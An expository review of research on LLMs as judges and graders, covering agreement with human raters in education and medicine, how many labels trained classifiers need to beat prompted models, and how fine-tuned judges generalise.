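When several people have graded the same answers, researchers can test whether replacing one of them with a model lowers agreement. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, using 631 German answers by students of economics and medicine that between two and five people had scored on 103 criteria. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, allows for chance but works with any number of raters. With a model in place of one person, agreement stayed the same or improved on 91 of the 103 criteria.

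This result is much better than those for the Austrian exams or the biology answers, but Baumartz and colleagues tried 523 combinations of model and prompt and reported the best, so it does not show that an untuned prompt works. Keeping agreement unchanged is also easier when the human raters already disagree a lot.

Agreement probably also depends on the kind of criterion. Baumartz and colleagues cite a study by Emrah Emirtekin and Yasin Özarslan of university students' short answers, in which four models agreed better with people on facts and definitions than on points requiring inference. The biology rubric also requires inference, such as deciding whether a vague sentence implies a change in energy production, even though its criteria may look like simple facts.

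### Medical records, diagnosis and safety

In medicine, researchers mostly use LLM judges to check text written by other models, such as summaries of patient records or answers to patients' questions. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 such studies and found that agreement with experts fell as tasks became less structured.

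| Kind of task | Reported agreement |
|---|---|
| Structured documentation, such as checking whether a record is complete | 0.82 to 0.93 |
| Partly structured assessment | 0.64 to 0.79 |
| Complex reasoning, including diagnosis | 0.47 to 0.71 |

The trend is plausible, but the ranges are rough. They combine different measures of agreement, and elsewhere the review gives a range of 0.47 to 0.90 for diagnostic reasoning. Some diagnostic tasks are probably easy to judge, such as when the judge only has to say whether two names refer to the same disease.

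*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger review of 134 studies, reports each measure of agreement with experts separately. The median was 0.83 for simple agreement (13 studies), 0.78 for Cohen's kappa (10 studies) and 0.69 for correlation (13 studies). These figures are encouraging, but they come from a small minority of the studies, and researchers may be more willing to publish agreement when it is high.

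Individual results in this review support the same distinction between structured and open tasks. LLM judges agreed with experts 89% of the time when they checked separate statements in summaries of hospital stays, but 73% of the time when they rated mental-health counselling. Small changes can also make an easy task hard. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts.

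Safety has received much less attention. Only five of the 54 studies of clinical decision support in the larger review dealt mainly with safety and quality. None of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review tested whether an LLM judge could tell minor errors from life-threatening ones. Thirteen of them used no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three. With so few experts, one unusually strict doctor can change how good a judge appears.

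### Disagreement among physicians

Doctors often disagree about open-ended medical answers, which limits how well any judge can match them. The MedJUDGE review cites two large tests that measured this disagreement. In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, macro-F1 ranged from 0.572 to 0.706 between a model and physicians, and from 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. In MedHELM, a set of medical tests, the intraclass correlation was 0.47 between a panel of models and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. This statistic measures how closely raters' scores match, with 1 for perfect agreement.

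Li and colleagues call such figures a performance ceiling for judges, but the agreement between two physicians is usually below the real limit. Suppose each physician reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, with independent errors, on a yes-or-no question. Two physicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The physicians agree with each other 68% of the time. A judge as good as one of them would agree with each physician at the same rate, while a perfect judge would agree 80% of the time. A judge that matches the physicians' agreement rate is therefore about as good as one physician and could still improve.

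Sometimes there is no single right verdict, because doctors reasonably differ about how cautious advice should be. If 60% of them would accept an answer and 40% would not, two doctors picked at random agree 52% of the time. A judge that always sided with the majority would agree with 60% of doctors, the most any judge could achieve. Both examples have such a limit, but researchers cannot find it just by comparing pairs of doctors. MedHELM's panel also had the advantage of combining several models' ratings.

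The way researchers combine experts' verdicts can affect measured agreement more than the choice of LLM judge does. In one study in the larger review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. If one doctor calls an answer safe and another calls it unsafe, the judge will agree with one of them whichever verdict it gives. Counting agreement with any expert therefore makes a judge look best where the experts are most divided.

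RAFT's two legal tasks rely largely on familiar phrases or written rules, so they resemble checking a medical record more than making a diagnosis. A mediator deciding whether to reframe a complaint or let the parties keep talking has less guidance, and experienced mediators might reasonably choose differently. A fair test would need several mediators' choices for each dispute, because a model that disagreed with one mediator might still agree with most of the others.

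### Missing information in medical answers

Raters can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models, acting as judges, could spot medical answers that left out something a patient needed to know. The models were Llama 3.3-70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B (which has extra biomedical training). They used two datasets. The first, MedExpert, had 540 chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, in which clinicians had marked omissions and rated how harmful each one was. The second had 1,281 HealthBench conversations.

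The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen incomplete answer a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. The judges' AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.56 on MedExpert and between 0.50 and 0.66 on HealthBench. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

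The respectable F1 scores of some of the judges are misleading, because a program that flagged every answer would do about as well. On HealthBench, where 77% of the answers were incomplete, that program would get an F1 of 0.87, and the best judge got 0.83. On MedExpert, the program would get 0.51, and the best judge got 0.52.

Judges did much better on HealthBench when they had clinicians' checklists for each question, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues rightly set this result aside. HealthBench has no ready-made verdicts on these answers, so they had GPT-4.1 apply the checklists and treated its verdicts as correct. The high AUCs show that the judges agreed with GPT-4.1 when both used the same checklist. Only MedExpert compares the judges directly with clinicians' annotations of the answers.

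DeLucia and colleagues also tried few-shot prompts with three or ten clinician-labelled examples. With a three-point scale, Llama's F1 on HealthBench rose from 0.07 to 0.61, mostly because it flagged far more answers. Across all the judges, average AUC rose by less than 0.02 on each dataset. The few-shot prompts changed the judges' threshold for flagging answers but did little to improve how well they ranked them. These prompts also included instructions to search for missing information and reason in four steps, so the examples may not have caused even the change in threshold.

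When an LLM judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases and were entirely different in 30.2%. One patient had asked about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician's objection was that the answer did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was that it left out warning signs and conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. An automatic editor that followed the judge's advice would have made the answer longer without adding the warning the clinician wanted.

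The percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the judges, compared the reasons. A judge's reason can also differ from the clinician's without being wrong, since an answer can have several gaps and the clinician may not list them all. But the judges' other errors suggest that their standards did differ from the clinicians'. When a judge flagged an answer that the clinician had accepted, the most common cause was a gap the clinician considered unimportant. When a judge accepted an answer that the clinician had rejected, it had usually missed the omission.

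The few-shot prompts changed this second kind of error. With the three-point scale, the share of wrongly accepted answers in which the judge missed the omission entirely fell from 77% to 50%, while the share in which it identified the omission but classed it as unimportant rose by 27 points. The judges became better at finding omissions, but their ratings of how much those omissions mattered still differed from the clinicians'.

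## Comparisons between prompting and training the model

Trained classifiers agreed with Ariely's verdicts on the biology answers more closely than prompted models did, and trained graders also outperformed prompted models on American school essays. But the trained models had hundreds or thousands of expert labels to learn from. A teacher with 50 or 500 graded answers has to decide whether to put a few of them in a prompt or train a model on all of them.

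### Soft prompts, LoRA and full fine-tuning

Prompting does not change the model's weights, whereas full fine-tuning can change all of them. Soft prompt tuning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of new parameters.

In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt of 20 vectors has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers to train.

LoRA works inside the model. A transformer spends much of its time multiplying vectors by large matrices, and a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million weights. LoRA replaces W with

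W + B × A

where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only A and B, which together hold 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. The 8 is called the rank. The saving comes at a price, which is easiest to see with a rank of 1 and a 3-by-3 matrix. If B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (0.1, 0, 0.2), their product changes the first row of W by (0.1, 0, 0.2), the second by (0.2, 0, 0.4) and the third not at all. Six numbers determine nine changes, so LoRA cannot adjust each weight independently.

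In 2021, Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts did much worse than full fine-tuning on small versions of T5, a family of Google language models, but matched it on the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) used a 3-billion-parameter model and only 20 to 70 labelled examples per task, which is much closer to the situation of a teacher with a few dozen graded answers. They could not get soft prompts to work reasonably well, and accuracy on the validation data varied widely during training.

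### T-Few and RAFT

Liu and colleagues therefore designed a method called T-Few. It starts from T0, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on many tasks. In each layer, T-Few trains three vectors that rescale the numbers passing through. If a layer produces (2, −1, 3) and the trained vector is (1, 0.5, 2), the next step receives (2, −0.5, 6). The vectors start as all ones, so they don't change the model's behaviour before training. The trained vectors take up 4.2 megabytes, or about a million numbers at four bytes each, which is 0.01% of the model.

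T-Few also adds two terms to the usual training objective. One lowers the probability of the wrong labels. The other corrects for label length, because a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a two-token label whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 gets 0.36, so it ranks below a one-token label with 0.5. T-Few instead compares the average log-probability per token, which ranks the two-token label higher.

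T-Few scored 75.8% on RAFT, compared with 62.7% for few-shot GPT-3 and 73.5% for the crowd workers. RAFT allowed a fair comparison because it supplies only 50 labels per task, has no validation set, and hides the test labels. Liu and colleagues also used RAFT's standard prompts and the same training settings for all eleven tasks. They had chosen those settings using other datasets, an approach Perez and colleagues call multi-distribution few-shot learning.

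The comparison used RAFT's labels fairly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training. T-Few could learn from all 50 examples, while GPT-3's context window often had room for only some. T0, the model T-Few starts from, had also been trained on many other labelled datasets before RAFT, and GPT-3 had not.

T-Few also needed far less computation to make predictions. With a typical 41 demonstrations, GPT-3 had to process 41 × 98 + 103 = 4,121 tokens for each new case, while T-Few processed only 103. Allowing for the models' sizes, Liu and colleagues estimated that each GPT-3 prediction took over 1,000 times as much computation as a T-Few prediction. Training T-Few took about as much computation as 20 GPT-3 predictions.

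### Instruction tuning as earlier training

T0's earlier training accounts for much of T-Few's success. Liu and colleagues also compared the models on nine datasets held out from T0's training, including RTE, WiC and COPA.

| Model | How it did the tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T5 adapted for ordinary language modelling, the basis of T0 | few-shot prompt | 49.6% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | few-shot prompt | 66.6% |
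| T0 | zero-shot prompt | 66.9% |
| T0 with T-Few | training on 20 to 70 examples | 72.4% |

The same underlying model scored 49.6% with demonstrations. After fine-tuning on other tasks, it scored 66.9% without demonstrations, matching a model 16 times larger. T-Few's training on the task itself added another 5.5 points.

Google had reported a similar result in 2021 with FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model instruction-tuned on more than 60 datasets. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given demonstrations. It even beat few-shot GPT-3 on several, including RTE and ANLI, which test the kind of text comparison GPT-3 was bad at.

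A zero-shot result from a current chat model still reflects adaptation. The user has supplied no labels, but the developer has trained the model on many tasks, and outsiders rarely know which. If those tasks included essay marking, accurate zero-shot grading would come partly from that training. The model would be just as useful to a school, but the result would be weaker evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar standard from a prompt.

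Earlier training can also give a model the wrong standard. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested models that take a text and a list of possible answers and return a probability for each answer instead of writing a reply. One of them, Nimble-9B, is the open model Qwen3.5-9B with a LoRA update that Nimble's developer trained on 2,676 synthetic examples. The update slightly improved the model's sorting of users' requests but lowered its macro-F1 in classifying the sentiment of financial news from 0.749 to 0.629. Nimble labelled 285 of 565 neutral sentences as positive, while the original model labelled 159 as positive. The human annotators had judged each sentence from an investor's point of view, and Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples may have reflected a different idea of "neutral".

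### How many labels training needs

With enough labels, a small trained model usually outperforms a large prompted one. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) estimates how many labels this takes. It compares BERT and RoBERTa, two small models fine-tuned on growing numbers of examples, with prompted models, including GPT-4o-mini and several open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Its main finding is that the small models needed 100 labels, on average across eight datasets, to outperform the prompted ones.

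The table shows how many labels the best small model needed to overtake the best prompted model. The columns headed "reliably" allow for variation between runs, and "never" means that even the full dataset was not enough.

| Task | To beat zero-shot | Reliably | To beat few-shot | Reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 350 | 900 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 350 | 500 | 375 | 700 |
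| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 350 | 700 | 500 | never |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 | never |
| Topic of a news story | 40 | 60 | 300 | 800 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 30 | 50 | 250 | 600 |
| What a user wants from a voice assistant | 30 | 40 | 50 | never |
| Topic of an encyclopaedia entry | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

In these columns, beating a zero-shot prompt takes a mean of 680 labels (median about 200), and beating a few-shot prompt takes a mean of about 1,900 (median about 340). The headline figure of 100 seems to come from pooling all the models, including weak ones. It is reasonable for sorting texts by topic but much too low for the yes-or-no tasks, which look more like grading.

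Variation between runs matters because chance affects both methods. A small model's accuracy depends on which examples it trains on and on its random starting values, and a few-shot prompt's accuracy depends heavily on which demonstrations it contains. Pecher and colleagues repeated fine-tuning 100 times and prompting 10 or 20 times. They counted a trained model as reliably better only when its mean score minus one standard deviation exceeded the prompted model's mean plus one standard deviation.

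Suppose a trained model averages 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a few-shot prompt averages 77% with a standard deviation of 3. The trained model has the higher average, but a poor run, one standard deviation below its average, scores 76%, while a good run of the prompt, one standard deviation above, scores 80%. If more labels raise the trained model's average to 83% with a standard deviation of 1.5, its poor run scores 81.5%, which is higher than the prompt's good run. On average, meeting this stricter standard required two to three times as many labels as achieving a higher average alone.

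The small model could do better on average even where the result is "never". On the voice-assistant requests, it was ahead on average from 50 labels onwards, but a lucky prompt could still match it. A school that trains one model and writes one prompt sees only one run of each, so it could easily pick the worse method.

### Whether the break-even point has moved

Nobody seems to have repeated that study with the strongest current chat models. More recently, though, Iqbal and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that, like Nimble, returns a probability for each permitted answer. They gave Jev no task labels and compared it with two models trained on increasing numbers of labels. These were DeBERTa, a small model of the same general type as BERT, and Qwen3.5-4B, trained with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights at low precision.

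| Task | Possible labels | Jev's macro-F1 | Labels for DeBERTa to overtake Jev | Labels for Qwen3.5-4B to overtake Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 0.514 | 100 to 250 | 100 or fewer |
| Sentiment of financial news | 3 | 0.752 | 250 to 500 | 100 or fewer |
| Type of question (TREC) | 6 | 0.922 | 1,000 to 2,500 | 500 to 2,500 |
| Users' requests (HWU64) | 64 | 0.908 | 2,500 to 5,000 | 500 to 2,500 |
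| Users' requests (CLINC150) | 150 | 0.978 | not with all 14,939 | 500 to 2,500, barely |

TREC appears in both studies, so it gives the most direct comparison over time. In the earlier study, a small model needed 30 labels to overtake the best zero-shot prompt. In the newer one, DeBERTa needed about 765 labels for its average score to pass Jev's. The break-even point has moved up, although the two studies used different small models and training settings, and TREC is old enough that Jev may have trained on it.

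For hate speech, however, a few hundred labels at most were still enough, because Jev applied the annotators' distinctions so poorly. DeBERTa reached 0.703 with all the training data. The hate speech result is probably the better guide for someone with an unusual standard to convey.

Better general models have also made training more effective. With 100 labelled examples, DeBERTa scored 76 points below Jev on CLINC150, partly because 50 of the 150 request types had no training example. Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the same examples, was only 2.6 points behind because it could read the options instead of learning each one from scratch.

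These figures slightly overstate the trained models' performance, because Iqbal and colleagues used a full set of validation labels to choose the training settings. When they chose each model's settings within its own label budget, DeBERTa overtook Jev at the same points, but Qwen3.5-4B only matched Jev on CLINC150. For both sets of users' requests, every system chose from a shortlist of 18 to 22 options that always included the right one.

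*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports a similar spread. The best trained baseline matched Jev with at most 20 labels for each of Banking77's 77 query types, but needed about 500 per category for consumer complaints about financial companies. The number of categories is therefore a poor guide to how many labels each one needs.

### Unstated conventions and 500 labels

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested Jev more widely by substituting it for the prediction method in 24 published papers, keeping each paper's label definitions and scoring. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, counting anything within half a point as a match. It did so on all eight test sets where the published method had not trained on the dataset's labels, but on only four of the other 38. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many hard cases,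 so these proportions are not typical of classification tasks.

The most common reason the researchers found was a labelling convention that the label's name did not reveal. They gave this as the main cause for 18 of the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short. In one hate speech dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. The count of 18 is approximate because a language model drafted the explanations and one of the researchers checked them.

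If unstated conventions are the problem, stating them should help. Adding sentences that spelled out the conventions raised scores by only 2.5 points on average. An automatic search that rewrote the questions and then fitted a simple statistical model to Jev's answers raised them by 14.4 points. Much of the useful information in the labels was therefore hard to put into a few written rules.

Šuppa and Kopčan also measured how much of the gap between Jev and the published methods different approaches could close with 500 training labels. In 13 comparisons, the search closed a median of 72%, fine-tuning a small model closed 59%, and using LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger open model, closed 97%. Each approach also needed validation labels, which brought the search's total to between 876 and 1,500. They developed the search partly on the test data of eight of the comparisons, but it did equally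 well on the five they added later.

DREsS, the essay collection in Šuppa and Kopčan's sample, is the closest to a teacher's problem. With no labels, Jev's weighted kappa was only 0.206, compared with 0.691 for the published method. The next table shows weighted kappa for each of the three qualities that the graders scored. Even the results in the first column relied on labels to set Jev's cutoffs between scores.

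| Quality | Jev, cutoffs set with labels | Jev, questions rewritten with 500 labels | Small model trained on the same labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.298 | 0.638 | 0.697 |
| Organisation | 0.421 | 0.620 | 0.659 |
| Language | 0.356 | 0.570 | 0.640 |

As with the American essays, a small model could learn the graders' standard from their scores. Jev did not already have that standard and could not get it from better cutoffs alone. The same labels improved Jev's scoring a great deal, so its main problem was probably that it lacked information about how these graders marked.

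Other companies' models had the same difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions was tested on 45 test sets, and on 41 of them it fell into the same broad category as Jev (matching the published method, somewhat behind it or far behind it).

### Chat models against trained classifiers

Comparisons with chat models are less systematic. Most compare one prompt with a model trained on a whole dataset, so they cannot show how many training examples a model needs to match prompting. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) found no consensus in earlier work about when zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts or fine-tuning work best, and newer results are also mixed.

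In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), the weakest of three fine-tuned models classified 72.9% of conflict events correctly, compared with 65.9% for the best commercial model, Gemini Flash. But the commercial models were given no demonstrations, so the gap is weak evidence of how well they could do with a well-written few-shot prompt.

*Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compared prompted chat models with MentalBERT, a small fine-tuned model, at detecting anxiety in social media posts. Claude Sonnet 5, with no training on the task, scored 0.846, ahead of MentalBERT at 0.831, but GPT-5.6-luna scored lower, at 0.806. MentalBERT's score fell to 0.702 when the researchers deleted keywords from the posts, so part of its success came from spotting particular words.

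In *Learning from Disagreement* (Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025), demonstrations narrowed the gap between prompting and training. On posts that trained annotators had labelled as sexist or non-sexist, 20 demonstrations raised Llama-3 70B's macro-F1 from 0.672 to 0.752. The best system in an earlier competition, a combination of models trained on up to 14,000 posts, had reached about 0.874. The Llama score is slightly inflated because it is the best test result among six few-shot versions.

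When accuracy is similar, cost can decide whether to prompt or train a model. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) puts the cost of a million classifications at $7 to $11 with small trained models and $463 to $2,702 with GPT-4o or Claude 4.5. Few-shot prompts were about four times as long as zero-shot ones, and few-shot prompting still did not outperform the best trained model. However, these were sentiment and news-topic tasks with plenty of training data. A school with 300 answers to grade would hardly notice the difference in running costs and would spend far more on labelling training data.

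### Judges trained on other models' answers

So far, the trained models have mostly learned to label one kind of text. Other researchers have trained LLM judges to assess anything a chat model writes, hoping for a cheap replacement for GPT-4. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four such judges on each other's test sets. The first three columns give the percentage of correct choices between two answers. The last gives the correlation with reference scores for single answers.

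| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

Prometheus, which was trained to score single answers, beat GPT-4 on its own test but did badly at choosing between two answers. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to choose between two answers and were poor at scoring one. Auto-J was trained on both formats and generalised best, even beating PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. GPT-4 supplied the reference judgements for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, so high scores there show agreement with GPT-4, not necessarily with people.

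Huang and colleagues concluded that the trained judges had become task-specific classifiers. To check this, they trained a DeBERTa model, about 20 times smaller than a typical judge, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, almost matching JudgeLM itself, but did much worse on Auto-J's test, perhaps because many of the texts there were too long for it. On Prometheus's test, the scores of three differently built models trained on the same data correlated at 0.95 or more with each other, but at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's scores.

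Changing the instructions also had little effect on the judges. When Huang and colleagues prompted Auto-J specifically to judge the factual accuracy of answers to questions, it was right 58.3% of the time, compared with 59.6% with its original, general prompt. A school that trained such a judge on one rubric could not expect to make it apply a revised rubric just by changing the prompt.

When the worse answer in a pair was more polished, the four judges chose the better one only 17% to 47% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%. The judges had apparently learned to favour fluent, detailed answers, which are better often enough in ordinary test data for this habit to produce good scores.

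Adding two to four demonstrations to the prompt did not help the fine-tuned judge models. JudgeLM's score fell from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test. Huang and colleagues write that general models gained from demonstrations, but their figures are mixed. On PandaLM's test, GPT-3.5 rose from 64.4% to 70.7%, while GPT-4 fell from 75.8% to 64.9%.

### Newer answers and unfamiliar questions

A trained judge may also go out of date as the models it assesses improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a hard mathematics problem. Some solutions came from older, weaker models and others from newer, stronger ones. A judge got credit only if it chose correctly when shown the pair in each order, so random guessing would score 25%.

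The table gives the results of their combined training method, which trains the judge to imitate good explanations and favour them over bad ones. Every column except the last shows results on problems that were not in the training data.

| Judge | Untrained, older answers | Untrained, newer answers | Trained on older, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer (familiar problems) |
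|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 65.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 81.3 |

All three trained judges scored 3 to 6 points lower on newer answers. The untrained models also scored 3 to 5 points lower on them, so newer answers must be harder to judge, though Singh and colleagues treat the trained judges' drop as a failure to generalise. Mistral-24B was the only model whose drop was clearly larger after training. Training on newer answers instead of older ones raised scores on newer answers by 4 to 8 points, which is better evidence that judges go out of date.

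Unfamiliar problems caused a larger drop. Judges trained and tested on newer answers scored 6 to 10 points lower on new problems than on problems from their training data, although the answers were new in both cases. The untrained models scored about the same on both sets, so the new problems were not harder. The judges had presumably memorised something about the familiar problems, perhaps the correct results.

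But training still improved performance on new problems, with Mistral-24B rising from 38.0% to 71.1%. Calling these judges task-specific classifiers therefore understates how well they generalise, at least when the new problems come from the same source as the old ones. The task also has an objectively right answer, and learning to check mathematics may carry over to new problems more easily than learning one examiner's idea of a sufficient explanation.

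Reinforcement learning may produce judges that adapt better to a new format. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two judges trained only on single images, for example by answering whether a picture matched its description. When asked to choose the better of two images, the judge trained by reinforcement learning did much better than the one trained by imitation, which struggled. Their training had already covered the underlying questions of image matching and safety, so only the format was new. Neither this result nor Jin and colleagues' essay grader, which also used reinforcement learning, shows that such a judge could apply a rubric that was not in its training.
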